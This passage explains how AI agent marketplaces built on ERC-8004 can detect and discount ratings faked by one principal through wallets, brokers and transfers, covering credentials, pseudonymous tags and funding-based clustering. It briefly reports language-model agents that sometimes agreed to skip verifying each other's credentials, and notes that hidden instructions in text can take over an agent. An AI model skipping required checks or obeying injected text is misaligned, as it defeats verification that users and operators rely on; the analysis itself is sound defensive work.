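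Ratings that were independent when customers gave them may still mislead after an agent is sold. RNWY, a service that promotes non-transferable identities as the remedy, describes a hypothetical buyer who acquires an agent with eight months of good history and then uses it for fraud. The agent's registry profile would not show other agents that someone else now controlled it. Registered agents with long rating histories do change owners. A spring 2026 copy of RNWY's *Agent8* page shows an agent with about 1,200 reviews and six transfers of ownership. According to the page, its flags describe patterns, not intent, and a transfer can move a token between two wallets of the same owner.

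A marketplace could restart the score after every transfer, but that would penalise companies for reorganising their accounts. It could instead keep the old ratings, mark the date of the transfer and show a separate score for the time since. This loses less information, and a cautious buyer's agent can still use only the newer score. ERC-8004 already does something similar for payments. A transfer clears the agent's payment wallet, and the new owner has to prove control of a new wallet before setting it.

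Control of an agent can also change while its recorded owner stays the same. ERC-8217, a proposed Ethereum standard, binds an agent to another token, such as one that represents a project. Whoever owns that token controls the agent. Selling the token transfers control without changing ERC-8004's ownership record, so a map built only from that record would miss the sale. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a non-transferable main identity to which the holder links the agent's registrations on separate networks. That would prevent open sales, though a seller could still hand over the private key.

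### Links that come to light late

A marketplace may take months to link P's last two wallets to P. It should then recompute the score from the beginning, applying the link from the earliest date the evidence supports. If it applied the link only from the day of discovery, the old ratings would still raise the score from 60 to 73.3.

On ERC-8004, only the wallet that submitted a rating can revoke it, so the marketplace cannot delete these ratings. It can instead leave them out of its own calculation and attach a public response to each one marking it as spam. Because the records remain, the marketplace can restore a customer's rating if the customer shows that the link was false. For that to work, it has to publish which ratings it left out and why, even though the explanation helps P avoid being caught the same way again.

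Recomputing the score does not help the buyers who hired the agent when its score was 73.3. P keeps what it earned from them and loses only a score it was never entitled to. If detection takes long enough, the fraud is profitable even if the marketplace eventually finds every wallet, so excluding the ratings cannot by itself deter a principal who plans to abandon the agent anyway.

### Outsiders between buyer and seller

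P can also place an independent broker between two of its agents. P's buyer agent gives a job to the broker, which passes it to P's transcription agent and rates the result. The map correctly shows three agents and two principals, and step 1 keeps the rating.

Whether the broker's rating should be kept depends on what the broker did. If the broker chose the transcription agent from several candidates and checked the transcript, the rating is its own opinion. If P told the broker whom to hire, the rating is P's opinion submitted under the broker's name. The order does not show outside demand in either case. If P pays the broker $5.50 and the broker pays P's agent $5, P has spent 50 cents to record a $5 sale.

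A marketplace can drop such a sale from its counts if both payments refer to the same job. Without that reference, it might subtract what P paid the broker from what the broker paid P, and count only the surplus. Here the surplus is negative, so the sale adds nothing to the count. But if two honest companies each bought $100 of services from the other, the surplus would be zero and their sales would add nothing either. Tracing the money alone doesn't help, since anyone P has paid may later spend some of it with P for their own reasons.

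Some intermediaries only sign for their clients. In the online discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard, one developer described a company whose agents pay through a regulated custodian, a firm that holds its clients' keys. The custodian's key signs both the payment and the rating, so the registry records the custodian as the customer. A cap per address would then give all the custodian's clients a single vote between them. If the seller uses the same custodian, a careless map of addresses to principals would also treat every other client's rating as self-dealing. The developer suggested a certificate in which the agent authorises the custodian's key to act for it, so that the rating counts as the agent's own. The marketplace could then look up the agent's principal, regardless of whose key signed.

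### Discounting doubtful ratings

A marketplace can rarely be certain that two agents share a principal, so it can give a doubtful rating less weight instead of deleting it. Quicknode's explorer, a website for browsing ERC-8004 agents, does this for one type of doubt: it discounts feedback from wallets with little history. If each of P's eight ratings had a quarter of the normal weight, the transcription agent would score (240 + 8 × 0.25 × 100) / (4 + 8 × 0.25) = 73.3, the same as if the marketplace had deleted six of them and missed two.

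Discounting reduces the harm to honest newcomers, whose wallets also lack history. But on its own, it only raises the number of wallets P needs. With 32 wallets at a quarter of the weight, P again has the influence of eight full ratings, and the score returns to 86.7. Ratings cost less than a cent each on the cheaper networks, so needing more wallets hardly deters P. A marketplace can prevent this by limiting the total weight of ratings that share a suspicious feature, as the cap does for ratings that share a principal.

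### How exchanges and consumer law treat insiders

Financial exchanges have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Accounts are under common beneficial ownership when the same people ultimately own what is in them. Rule 534 of CME Group, which runs several large American futures exchanges, forbids entering buy and sell orders between such accounts with the intent to avoid market risk or price competition. CME's guidance accepts trades between them when independent decision-makers placed the orders for separate business reasons, neither knew of the other's order, and the orders met by chance in the open market.

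The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers, applies a similar test to trading software. It generally treats an unintentional trade between unrelated algorithms of the same firm as genuine. Firms must have procedures to prevent a pattern of such trades between related algorithms. The authority presumes algorithms are related if they belong to the same smallest unit of the firm's internal controls.

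Two agents of a language company could meet that standard. The translation agent might search the whole marketplace for a proofreader, compare prices, and choose the company's own proofreading agent without knowing who owned it. An exchange would have good reason to accept the purchase, because the order was a real offer that a stranger could have taken. A rating has to meet a stricter condition, because the principal profits when the proofreading agent looks good, even if the translation agent decided independently. So the exemption for independent decisions is a reason not to punish the purchase, but it doesn't justify counting the rating.

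The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, adopted in August 2024, forbids a company's officers and managers from reviewing its products without clearly disclosing their connection to the company. They also may not ask employees or close relatives for reviews without telling them to disclose their own connection. Separate provisions ban reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product. The commission wrote the rule with human reviewers in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to a company's software agent that actually bought the service.

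The rule relies on disclosure for insider reviews, while same-principal exclusion removes the rating. Disclosure suits a human reader, who sees "I work here" above a review and takes it less seriously, but it doesn't affect an average of numbers unless the formula accounts for it. An agent marketplace could combine the two by requiring principals to declare ratings between their own agents, showing those ratings publicly and giving them no weight in the score. The marketplace could then penalize P for failing to declare a rating, whereas if it only left the rating out, P would lose nothing beyond the fee.

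### Should honest internal dealing earn reputation?

Ratings between agents of the same principal arguably deserve some weight. A proofreading agent that has checked ten thousand drafts for its owner's translation agent has more experience than a newcomer. The translation agent may also be its best-informed customer, having seen far more of its work than an outsider who ordered once. If internal work is ignored, a company that tests its agents thoroughly before offering them to the public starts with the same reputation as one that has tested nothing.

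But the marketplace cannot distinguish ten thousand useful jobs from ten thousand pointless ones that P ordered to build up a record, paying little more than the fees. Credit for internal work would also grow with the number of agents a principal owns, so large companies could generate experience internally that a small competitor would have to earn from strangers. And if the internal work was good, outsiders should notice, because the translation agent's customers receive the proofread text and can rate it.

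The second argument is stronger where the score combines opinions. The sister agent may be well informed, but a reader cannot tell whether its rating reflects what it knows or its principal's interest. The argument is weaker for measurements, such as how often an agent answered within a second or whether its output passed a test that outsiders can repeat, because these do not depend on who paid for the job. An internal record of such measurements could help a new agent find its first customers, provided that the marketplace shows it separately, labels it as the principal's own and lets an independent party check it. Even then, the record covers only the jobs that P selected, which may have been the easy ones.

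## Tying each agent to a verified principal

A marketplace can fill in its principal map by requiring each agent to show a credential that leads back to the person or company controlling it before it can sell or rate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a rule for markets in which human overseers can monitor and halt agents. To trade, each agent would need a permanent cryptographic identifier in a central directory, linked to the verified legal identity of its human or corporate owner. The main purpose was to trace harmful actions to someone accountable, but the same record would show which agents have the same owner.

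Reid and colleagues recommended two identity controls against Sybil attacks. The first limits each human to one root credential, from which the credentials of that person's agents derive. The second links every agent to its human principal in a way that lets other agents see when several share one. A reputation system could then disregard endorsements that all lead back to the same principal. Both controls are needed, because P could attach each of its wallets to a different root credential if there were no limit, and nobody would know which wallets P's single credential covers if there were no link. They cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each.

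### From the principal to the agent

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits what the agent may do. The principal map needs only the first, but one signed document can do both jobs. If P wants to list its transcription agent, the procedure could run as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government or a bank, checks P and gives it a root credential that works only with a secret key P keeps.
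2. The agent's software generates a separate pair of keys for the agent.
3. P signs a delegation, which states that the agent with this public key acts for P, what it may do and until when.
4. The marketplace sends the agent a random number to sign. The signature shows that the applicant holds the agent's key and has not merely copied the delegation.
5. The marketplace checks the issuer's signature on the root credential and P's signature on the delegation, confirms that nobody has revoked either, and enters the agent in the map under P.

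In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a wallet carries out an agent's action only if the wallet's owner also owns the agent, has delegated that action to it for a stated period that is now running, and has not revoked the delegation. The stated period also provides the dates needed for the principal map when an agent changes owners.

Signatures do not limit how many agents P can have. The proof in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* rules out impersonation, where an attacker poses as somebody else's agent, but not the mass creation of new, valid identities. The paper relies on the cost of registration to deter that. P can sign a thousand delegations, and an honest company may need to. These do not harm the score as long as they all lead to the same root credential.

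The marketplace has to run the same check on raters. Otherwise P could register its seller properly and still praise it from anonymous wallets. The marketplace should run the check in ordinary code rather than leave it to the agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports on a trial in which language-model agents were supposed to verify each other's credentials but occasionally agreed to skip the step. P should keep the root key away from its agents, because an instruction hidden in text that an agent reads can take control of the agent.

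### Agents created by other agents

An agent may start helper agents, each of which can have a wallet and submit ratings. Tomašev and colleagues propose extending the owner's verified identity to these helpers. In practice, the parent agent signs a delegation for the helper, and the marketplace traces the signatures back to P's root credential.

*AI Identity* (2026) recommends that each agent sign for both its neighbours in this chain, the principal above it and the delegate below it. Requiring both sides to sign each link would also stop one side from declaring a false link on its own. If P's signature alone were enough, P could declare a dissatisfied customer's agent to be P's own helper, and the marketplace would drop that customer's bad rating as self-dealing.

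Hiring an agent, unlike creating one, does not place it under the hirer's principal in the map. If P's agent hires Q's proofreading agent, the proofreader works for P on that job, but Q still controls it, so it stays under Q. Some agents answer to two principals. The access-control survey describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. A marketplace should list such an agent under both principals and discard any ratings it gives to either principal's agents.

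*AI Identity* also warns that a principal can run hundreds of copies of one agent at once, all with the same credential, to inflate any count of participants. A marketplace that caps votes per principal is safe from this, because all the copies trace back to the same principal.

### What a root credential proves

Verifying somebody's identity does not establish that they have not registered before. An account with a bank, payment company or marketplace that verifies its customers shows that somebody presented a document, phone number or payment card at sign-up. If the platform checks only that a passport is genuine, its holder can open a second account with the same passport. If it compares each applicant with its existing customers, a second account requires another phone number, another card or somebody else's passport, depending on what it compares. Reid and colleagues note that the phone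 number or card would itself depend on an earlier identity check, and that such methods are hard to scale.

A company's root credential can come from the official register of companies. It proves that the company exists and, if the issuer also checks this, that the applicant may act for it. One owner can get more credentials by registering more companies, so each extra credential costs as much as a registration. Suppose that registration costs $100 and that the marketplace gives each principal one vote. P owns the transcription agent in its own name and sets up two companies, whose agents each rate it 100. With the four honest ratings of 60, this raises the score from 60 to 73.3 for $200. Two anonymous wallets on Base would have had the same effect for about a cent. The attack is much more expensive with companies, but P pays to register them only once, so using them to praise twenty of its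 agents costs $10 per agent.

Proof of personhood is evidence that the holder is a human being who has not already received a credential from the same issuer. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that the issuer give each person at most one credential, and that the person be able to use it under a different pseudonym at every service without the issuer or the services being able to link those pseudonyms. A state could issue such a credential to every holder of a tax number. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes another approach, BrightID, which judges whether a user is unique by their connections to people it has already verified.

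P can get a second credential from the same issuer only if the check fails or P rents or borrows someone else's, but it can also apply to a different issuer. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that people can choose one that they trust and that suits them. A marketplace that accepts credentials from three issuers without comparing their records gives P up to three votes.

A limit per person does not limit companies, because each company is a separate principal and one person can own ten. Adler and colleagues use "person" only for human beings. Reid and colleagues count organisations as principals, but their one-credential rule applies only to humans. Requiring a human representative for each company would not help much, since P could name a different employee for each. A marketplace would have to identify who ultimately controls each company and treat all companies with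 the same controller as one principal. This works for small firms with one owner. A company with thousands of shareholders may have no single controller, but the marketplace can at least group subsidiaries under their parent company.

### Testing for common control without names

A marketplace can check whether a rater and a seller share a principal without learning who that principal is. Each principal supplies a tag, a number computed from a secret s that belongs to its root credential and a public number g that stands for the marketplace:

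tag = gˢ

The marketplace does the calculation in a finite set of numbers, where raising g to a power is easy but recovering the exponent from the result is extremely hard. *OrionLink* (2026), a design for logging in to websites, uses a formula of the same form, with the service's identifier as the base and the user's identifier as the exponent.

A toy example uses only remainders after division by 23. P's secret is 7 and Q's is 4, and the numbers 2 and 3 stand for two marketplaces. P's tag in the first marketplace is the remainder of 2⁷ = 128, which is 13.

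| Principal | Tag in marketplace 1 | Tag in marketplace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 13 | 2 |
| Q | 16 | 12 |

In the first marketplace, all of P's agents carry the tag 13. The marketplace drops a rating if the rater and the seller both have that tag. If two raters of Q's agent have it, they share one vote. In the second marketplace, all of P's agents carry the tag 2.

With numbers this small, anyone could find P's secret s by trying every possibility. Real systems use sets so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover s or match the two tags. There must also be no known relation between the marketplaces' numbers. In the example, 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, so anyone can turn P's first tag into its second by raising 13 to the eighth power. Designers avoid this by deriving each number from the marketplace's name with a function that scrambles the name.

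P must not be able to choose its tag. *BISON* (2024), another login design, explains that if one account can show a service several unlinkable identifiers, one verified user can create any number of identities there. P therefore submits its tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the marketplace that the tag comes from the secret in a valid root credential without revealing the secret or the credential. P can do this once for each agent and include the agent's public key in the proof, so that the agent never holds the secret. Helpers that the agent creates inherit its tag.

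The method rests on several assumptions:

- The issuer gives each principal only one secret. If P has a personal credential and one for its company, it has two tags.
- A principal that loses its secret gets the same one back, or the issuer tells marketplaces which new tag replaces the old one. If neither happens, P can report a loss whenever it wants a clean record.
- The issuer does not know the secret, or people trust it not to use it. In *OrionLink*, the identity provider assigns the identifiers from which the pseudonyms derive. *bpK#* (2026), a design for national identity systems, deliberately lets a central authority translate a person's pseudonym from one domain to another, while service providers cannot match them even if they pool their data.
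- Nothing else connects the tags. If P's agent uses the same wallet or public registry number in both marketplaces, anyone can see that the two tags belong together, and with them all of P's other agents in both places.

The last assumption is hard to meet on a public blockchain. To keep its two tags unlinked, P would need to use separate agents for each marketplace and fund them separately.

### What the schemes of 2026 reveal

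ERC-8004 shows everyone which address owns an agent, but not who controls the address. According to *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, even a single agent registered on several blockchains has an unrelated number on each. The agent's description file can list the other numbers, but nothing verifies the owner's claim. TAP lets the owner publicly prove the connection with a signature. Linking is voluntary, and it benefits an owner with good records on several networks, but P has no reason to link its false customers to its seller.

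Payment companies have introduced identity schemes for agents that buy things. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made the purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. These schemes are meant to show that an agent is genuine and that its user authorised the payment. A purchase passes these checks even when one principal controls both the buying and selling agents, because that principal did authorise the payment. A bank or payment network may know the account holders on both sides and could compare them, but *Provable Authority* doesn't mention such a comparison when describing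 these protocols.

Inside companies, identity management is further along. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes products from vendors such as Okta and Ping Identity that register every agent, tie it to a human or organisational sponsor and let the operator audit what it does. The operator can then see which agents share a sponsor, but registration alone does not give an outside buyer that information.

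He and colleagues describe a national identity layer for agents in China. Several of them work for the public bodies that run it, and they described it as built, in internal testing and due for public launch in the third quarter of 2026. A person proves their identity once, including a face check, to a service of the Ministry of Public Security. The service then gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number that stands for the person but does not reveal their name. The center issues a credential for each agent the person links. Companies go through the same process, except that the check runs against the official register of organisations. Helper agents that share their parent's connection software also share its credential and key, so a signature does not show which of them acted. Same-principal exclusion would still work on them, but a marketplace could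 not give them separate scores.

All of a person's agents share one reference number at the State Information Center, which can therefore group them without knowing whose they are. A service that deals with an agent learns only that it has a verified principal, and anything else the agent chooses to disclose. The credential also contains a pseudonymous identifier for the person. Marketplaces that required agents to disclose it could recognise agents of the same principal, but the identifier would be the same in every marketplace, which a per-marketplace tag is meant to avoid.

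In these schemes, mainly an operator can see which agents share a principal, and counterparties see this only when the principal discloses it. Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no deployed reputation system yet had the identity infrastructure needed to resist Sybil attacks.

### Objections from privacy and open entry

Honest principals may have good reasons to hide which agents they own. If the law firm orders the translation of a merger contract from one agent and a company valuation from another, anyone who can connect the orders may guess the deal. He et al. argue more generally that platforms have exploited people's identities commercially once they knew them. They answer that an agent can have a verified principal without any business learning who that principal is. Tags hide the principal's name, but a public tag would still connect the law firm's two orders.

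The marketplace could keep the tags private and publish only the filtered scores, though buyers would then have to trust its filtering. It could also use narrower tags, with g standing for a single seller instead of the whole marketplace. P would have to publish its tag for its own agent when listing it, and every rater would supply a tag for that agent. Matching tags would still reveal a self-rating or a double vote, while the law firm's tags for two different sellers would not match. However, the marketplace could no longer detect that one principal was attacking ten rivals, or ban P from the whole market after catching it once.

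Government issuers also raise concerns about surveillance. In the Chinese design, a legal authority that wants to know who is behind an agent must obtain the reference number from the State Information Center and then the name from the ministry's service, because neither body can link the two alone. He and colleagues concede that no technical barrier stops a state that compels both, and that a scheme requiring several parties to cooperate cryptographically to reveal a name would resist abuse better. They suggest choosing between designs according to whether principals have more to fear from companies or from the state. They advise against this kind of system where courts cannot restrain the authorities.

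Requiring credentials also shuts some people out. Adler and colleagues say any personhood system has to manage risks to equitable access and free expression, as well as risks from the power of issuers. Accepting more issuers helps people who lack the documents one issuer requires or who distrust it, but each issuer the marketplace adds may also give P another vote.

A more basic objection is that credentials require somebody to decide who may enter. Zhang and colleagues describe letting agents register and trade without an operator's permission as a way to promote efficiency and autonomy. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel them to find one. They compare this with website security, where Let's Encrypt, a free, automated certificate issuer, became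 nearly universal. Nobody has built an equivalent for agents, although the technical standards are mature. Credentials are also hard to revoke without a central provider that stays in touch with everyone who might check them. Current decentralised systems get around this by making credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

A marketplace can partly answer the open-entry objection by letting anyone trade but counting only ratings from customers with a credential. The market stays open, and customers who want influence have a reason to apply. He and colleagues make a similar distinction for the Chinese system, where binding is voluntary but pressure to bind will grow as more services ask for it. Like any rule that ignores unknown addresses, this one excludes ratings from honest customers who have not identified themselves, and on ERC-8004 it would at first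 exclude nearly every rating. A marketplace that wants to use those ratings in the meantime has to work out from the wallets' records which wallets belong to the same principal.

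## Inferring common control from funding and behaviour

P does not disclose which wallets it uses to pose as its customers, but the wallets leave traces. Each needs money from somewhere before it can act, and the software that runs them tends to repeat the same behaviour. An investigator uses these traces to infer links, each a claim that two wallets probably share a principal, and joins the links into clusters. The resulting principal map consists of guesses, with an unknown number of missed and false links.

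### Following the money

A wallet's first funder is the address that first sends it the network's own currency, which it needs to pay fees. The blockchain records that transfer permanently, so the principal can later change how the wallet behaves but not who funded it. Ling and colleagues note that research on other blockchain markets has repeatedly found common funding to be one of the strongest signs of coordination. The sign is stronger when wallets receive identical sums at nearly the same time.

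Because exchanges and wallet providers fund the wallets of many unrelated people, Ling and colleagues accept a shared funder as evidence of common control only if it is bespoke, meaning that nearly all the wallets it funded belong to one seller's group of payers. They stop tracing funds at exchanges, bridges (services that move money between blockchains) and other addresses that serve the public.

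They also link wallets whose addresses share an improbable pattern. Software can generate wallets until it finds one whose address ends in chosen characters, and some operators do this for a whole batch. A shared ending suggests common control only if it is long. Addresses use 16 different characters, so one address in 16⁴ = 65,536 has any given four-character ending by chance. Among the 491,587 payers in Ling and colleagues' data, about seven or eight would have that ending by chance. An eight-character ending occurs by chance about once in 4.3 billion addresses.

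A company that runs its own marketplace also has records that readers of a public registry can't see, such as login keys, billing details and each agent's network address. Two agents that use the same login key almost certainly have the same operator. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because unrelated agents may run at the same cloud provider. P can also avoid sharing an address by renting a different one for each agent.

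### Timing

Much of the work on timing comes from airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to its early users and some people open many wallets to collect several shares. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) grouped accounts that had behaved similarly in the same applications, then looked for regular transfers between them to confirm each group. In *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025), Liu, Huang and colleagues found that wallets controlled by the same person tend to receive their first money for fees, make their first transaction and join the airdrop at similar times. They also found that simpler models produced too many false alarms for practical use.

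A regular schedule is weaker evidence among agents, since honest agents follow schedules too. But Ling and colleagues found a difference when they measured how strongly each x402 payer's activity rises and falls over 24 hours, where zero means no variation. The median was 0.79 for payers of advertised services that belonged to no known operator, compared with 0.12 for payers in linked clusters and 0.08 for payers whose money provably circulated. The measure misclassifies many individual payers, and an operator can easily program a script to pause at night.

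Throwaway wallets were a poor clue to common control in the same data. About 2 per cent of payers in the circular and linked groups were active on only one day, against 73 per cent of all payers. An operator who wants a high payment count keeps using the same wallets, whereas one who wants ratings can discard each wallet after use.

### Repeated scores, sweeps and mutual praise

Xiong and colleagues measure how a group of raters behaves with three quantities. If the group wrote N ratings for A different agents, and these ratings cover M different pairs of rater and agent, then

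fan-out = A / N

repeated share = 1 − M / N

Many ratings for few agents give a low fan-out and a high repeated share. A group that works through a long list and rates each agent once has a high fan-out and a repeated share of zero, a pattern the researchers call a queue sweep. For the variety of scores or tags they use the effective number

D = 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is the share of the group's ratings that have a particular score or pair of tags. A group that always gives 100 has D = 1, and one that gives 90 and 100 equally often has D = 2.

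They applied these measures to one group on each network. On Ethereum, nine linked wallets wrote 90 ratings for three agents. Their repeated share was 0.70, which means the ratings covered 27 distinct wallet-agent pairs, so every wallet rated all three agents. The effective number of scores was only 1.7, but the effective number of tag pairs was 17.9, so a detector that looked for repeated tags would probably have missed the group.

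On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked wallets rated 312 agents, averaging about eight ratings per wallet-agent pair. They wrote 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. The 80 wallets on Base that each rated ten agents behaved even more uniformly. Of these, 56 made eight transactions, submitted ten ratings in a row, and then stopped.

Such uniformity shows that the wallets probably ran the same software, but different principals can run the same software. Xiong and colleagues found the same trading-agent description in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. Ownership there was spread widely, with the top 1 per cent of wallets holding 12.1 per cent of the agents. A platform that supplies ready-made agents to many customers would produce this pattern. If it also supplied code for rating other agents, its customers' scores and tags would match.

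Reciprocal high ratings between two agents are another sign of coordination. But honest businesses also buy from each other, and P can avoid the pattern by using some wallets only as customers. Ling and colleagues found almost no reciprocity in x402 payments. In the circular groups, payers sent money to a seller through x402 and it came back through ordinary transfers, so a detector limited to purchases would have missed the return flow.

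### One marketplace's detectors

Agoragentic, a marketplace, published an account of an attack that began two days after it launched on 28 February 2026. An agent called Revenue Cell 27b3 listed 15 services at one cent per call. Thirty buyer agents made about 6,000 purchases from it in under four hours, 96 per cent of all purchases the marketplace had recorded. The marketplace's operator had already written detectors for self-dealing, mutual trading loops, sudden bursts of activity, Sybil clusters and refund abuse, but had not connected them to the live system. A routine database audit uncovered the attack.

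The operator claims that each detector would have caught it. The evidence for this is good for the Sybil cluster detector. Five buyers registered within 17 seconds, eight within 34 seconds and four within two seconds. But nine others, who made about 5,000 of the purchases, registered over 106 minutes, so timing alone might have missed most of the damage. All 30 buyers bought only from this seller, which is harder to explain innocently. For the loop detector, the account cites only the low price per call and does not explain how the marketplace established that one party controlled both sides.

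### From pairs to clusters

Each signal links two wallets at a time, and the marketplace needs groups. The simplest procedure starts with every wallet in a group of its own and merges two groups whenever a link joins a member of one to a member of the other. Wallets A and C can then end up together without any direct evidence that connects them:

```
Correct groups:              A -- B -- C     D -- E
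After a false link C -- D:   A -- B -- C -- D -- E
```

Suppose P controls 40 wallets, Q controls 60, and the marketplace has grouped both sets correctly. It then finds that one of P's wallets and one of Q's received money from the same exchange address. If the marketplace treats this as a link, it merges the two groups, and that one mistake creates 2,400 false links between P's 40 wallets and Q's 60. P and Q then share a single vote, and the marketplace drops every rating that Q's agents gave P's.

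Long chains are unreliable even when each link looks good. If each link has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, a chain of ten has only a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of being entirely correct. A marketplace can reduce the danger by not tracing through busy public addresses, and by requiring two kinds of evidence with different causes before it merges large groups. Identical scores and identical timing don't meet this requirement if both may come from one widely used program. A common funder and the return of money to that funder do, because they are separate acts. Stricter merging also misses more of P's wallets, so the marketplace has to decide which error is worse for it.

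### The ERC-8004 study

Xiong and colleagues applied the first-funder signal to the raters on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch of the registries in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the address that first sent each rater some of the network's own currency.
2. If that address is itself a rater, find its first funder too, and continue back to the root of the chain.
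3. Put all raters with the same root into one cluster, including raters on different networks if the same address funded them.
4. Flag the raters whose funding connects them with other raters.

The researchers left out funders that are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, because they regarded links through them as products of shared infrastructure. They kept ordinary accounts, including those that have delegated some functions to a contract. The table gives the results. Its last two rows cover only agents that lost some ratings but kept at least one.

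| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Agents that lost only some ratings | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
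| Median change in their scores | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

On BNB Smart Chain, the 20 linked raters described earlier wrote 21,863 ratings, or 74 per cent of the network's total, so the percentages for that network depend mostly on one funder's wallets. On Ethereum, the flagged raters wrote about three ratings each, while the others averaged about eleven.

The number of agents left without ratings also depends on how many raters each agent had. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covered Ethereum until 9 June, found that 95 per cent of registered agents had no raters and about nine in ten of the rest had exactly one. Removing that one rater erases the agent's score, whether the rater was a false customer or an honest one whose funding history happened to look suspicious.

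### Coordination or self-dealing?

The first-funder method does not include the owner of the rated agent, so it finds coordination but cannot by itself show self-dealing. A direct test would also trace the funding of each agent's owner, then count the ratings where the rater and the agent's owner trace back to the same source. Xiong and colleagues do not report this count.

Removing the flagged ratings lowered scores on Ethereum but raised them on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, the median barely moved while the mean rose by 5.2 points. Simple self-praise does not explain this pattern, because if most flagged ratings were self-praise, removing them should lower scores on every network.

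However, the comparison covers only 3.6 per cent of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and about a tenth of those on the other two networks. An agent whose only praise comes from its own principal loses all its ratings and is excluded from the comparison. Self-praise could therefore be common among the 3,356 agents on BNB Smart Chain that lost all their ratings, even though scores rose among the 154 that kept some.

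Ratings use different units, which makes the changes in score harder to interpret. On Base, 2,946 ratings under the tag "trade" have the value zero, apparently meaning "no", and 957 under "miner-vouch" have the value one, apparently meaning "yes". Both count as very low scores when averaged with marks out of 100, so removing them would raise an agent's score even if nobody had meant to criticise it.

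The flagged raters' choice of agents on Base is also hard to explain as ordinary self-promotion. Of the 28,592 rated agents there, 11,800 had no description file, so a buyer could not learn from the registry how to order from them, but flagged raters had rated 98.5 per cent of those 11,800. Somebody may be building up records for later use or sale. However, a service that automatically assessed every agent in the registry from several wallets would leave much the same trace, and common tags on Base such as "trustscore", "contractrisk" and "counterparty" are consistent with that explanation.

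The best evidence of deliberate promotion comes from Ethereum. Among agents with a valid description file and at least one listed service, flagged raters wrote 61.1 per cent of the ratings, a higher share than for any other type of agent. For those agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attackers concentrate on the agents buyers are most likely to choose. The higher scores support this, but they do not show whether the agents' owners were responsible for them.

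### How many links are false?

Xiong and colleagues report no rate of false links. They leave out smart contracts, but shared services can still link unrelated users, because exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, which the researchers do not describe excluding. Two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange address and later each rated an agent would both count as Sybil raters.

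Such coincidences become more frequent as the number of raters grows. Suppose an exchange address is the first funder of a share s of all wallets, and that n raters are unrelated strangers. The chance that one of its customers shares the funder with at least one other rater is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹

If the address funds one wallet in a thousand, this comes to 7 per cent for the 76 raters on BNB Smart Chain, 46 per cent for the 618 on Ethereum and 95 per cent for the 3,073 on Base. The share of raters that the study flagged rises in the same order. That may be a coincidence, and the repetitive behaviour of the groups described above is strong evidence that at least those groups were coordinated. But the difference between 59.2 and 90.6 per cent does not establish a difference in honesty.

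To help settle the matter, researchers could apply the same rule to a comparison group of 3,073 wallets of similar age on Base that had never rated anyone, and see how many share a first funder. The 90.6 per cent flagged among raters would be alarming if the rule flagged only 20 per cent of the comparison group, but would mean little if it flagged 85 per cent. A sample of wallets whose owners are known would be better, because researchers could see directly which links were false.

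The method also misses links. Its main rule excludes smart contracts as funders, so it does not link the 80 uniform wallets on Base by their first funding, which came through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues found these wallets separately by looking up who had triggered the contract's payments, which they could do for 155 of the 157 contract-funded raters on Base.

The funding graph, as defined, continues backwards only through addresses that are themselves raters. P can therefore evade it even more simply by sending money to eight intermediate wallets that never rate anyone and having each one fund a different false customer. The eight customers then have eight different roots, and each needs one more transfer. Tracing further back would catch this, but it would also trace more unrelated raters to the same exchange.

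### Circular payments

Payments offer a test that ratings lack, because an investigator can follow where the money ends up. Ling and colleagues sorted their 136.7 million x402 payments by whether the money left the payer's group:

| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a fully closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group that is not fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
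| Outside any group the researchers found | 15.0% | 29.1% |

The researchers count a group as closed only if no money leaves it. A group that sends even one cent to an outsider moves to the second row. Apart from wallets that paid themselves, only four groups met this standard, and their sellers took in $779,489. The researchers call only the payments in the first row fictitious.

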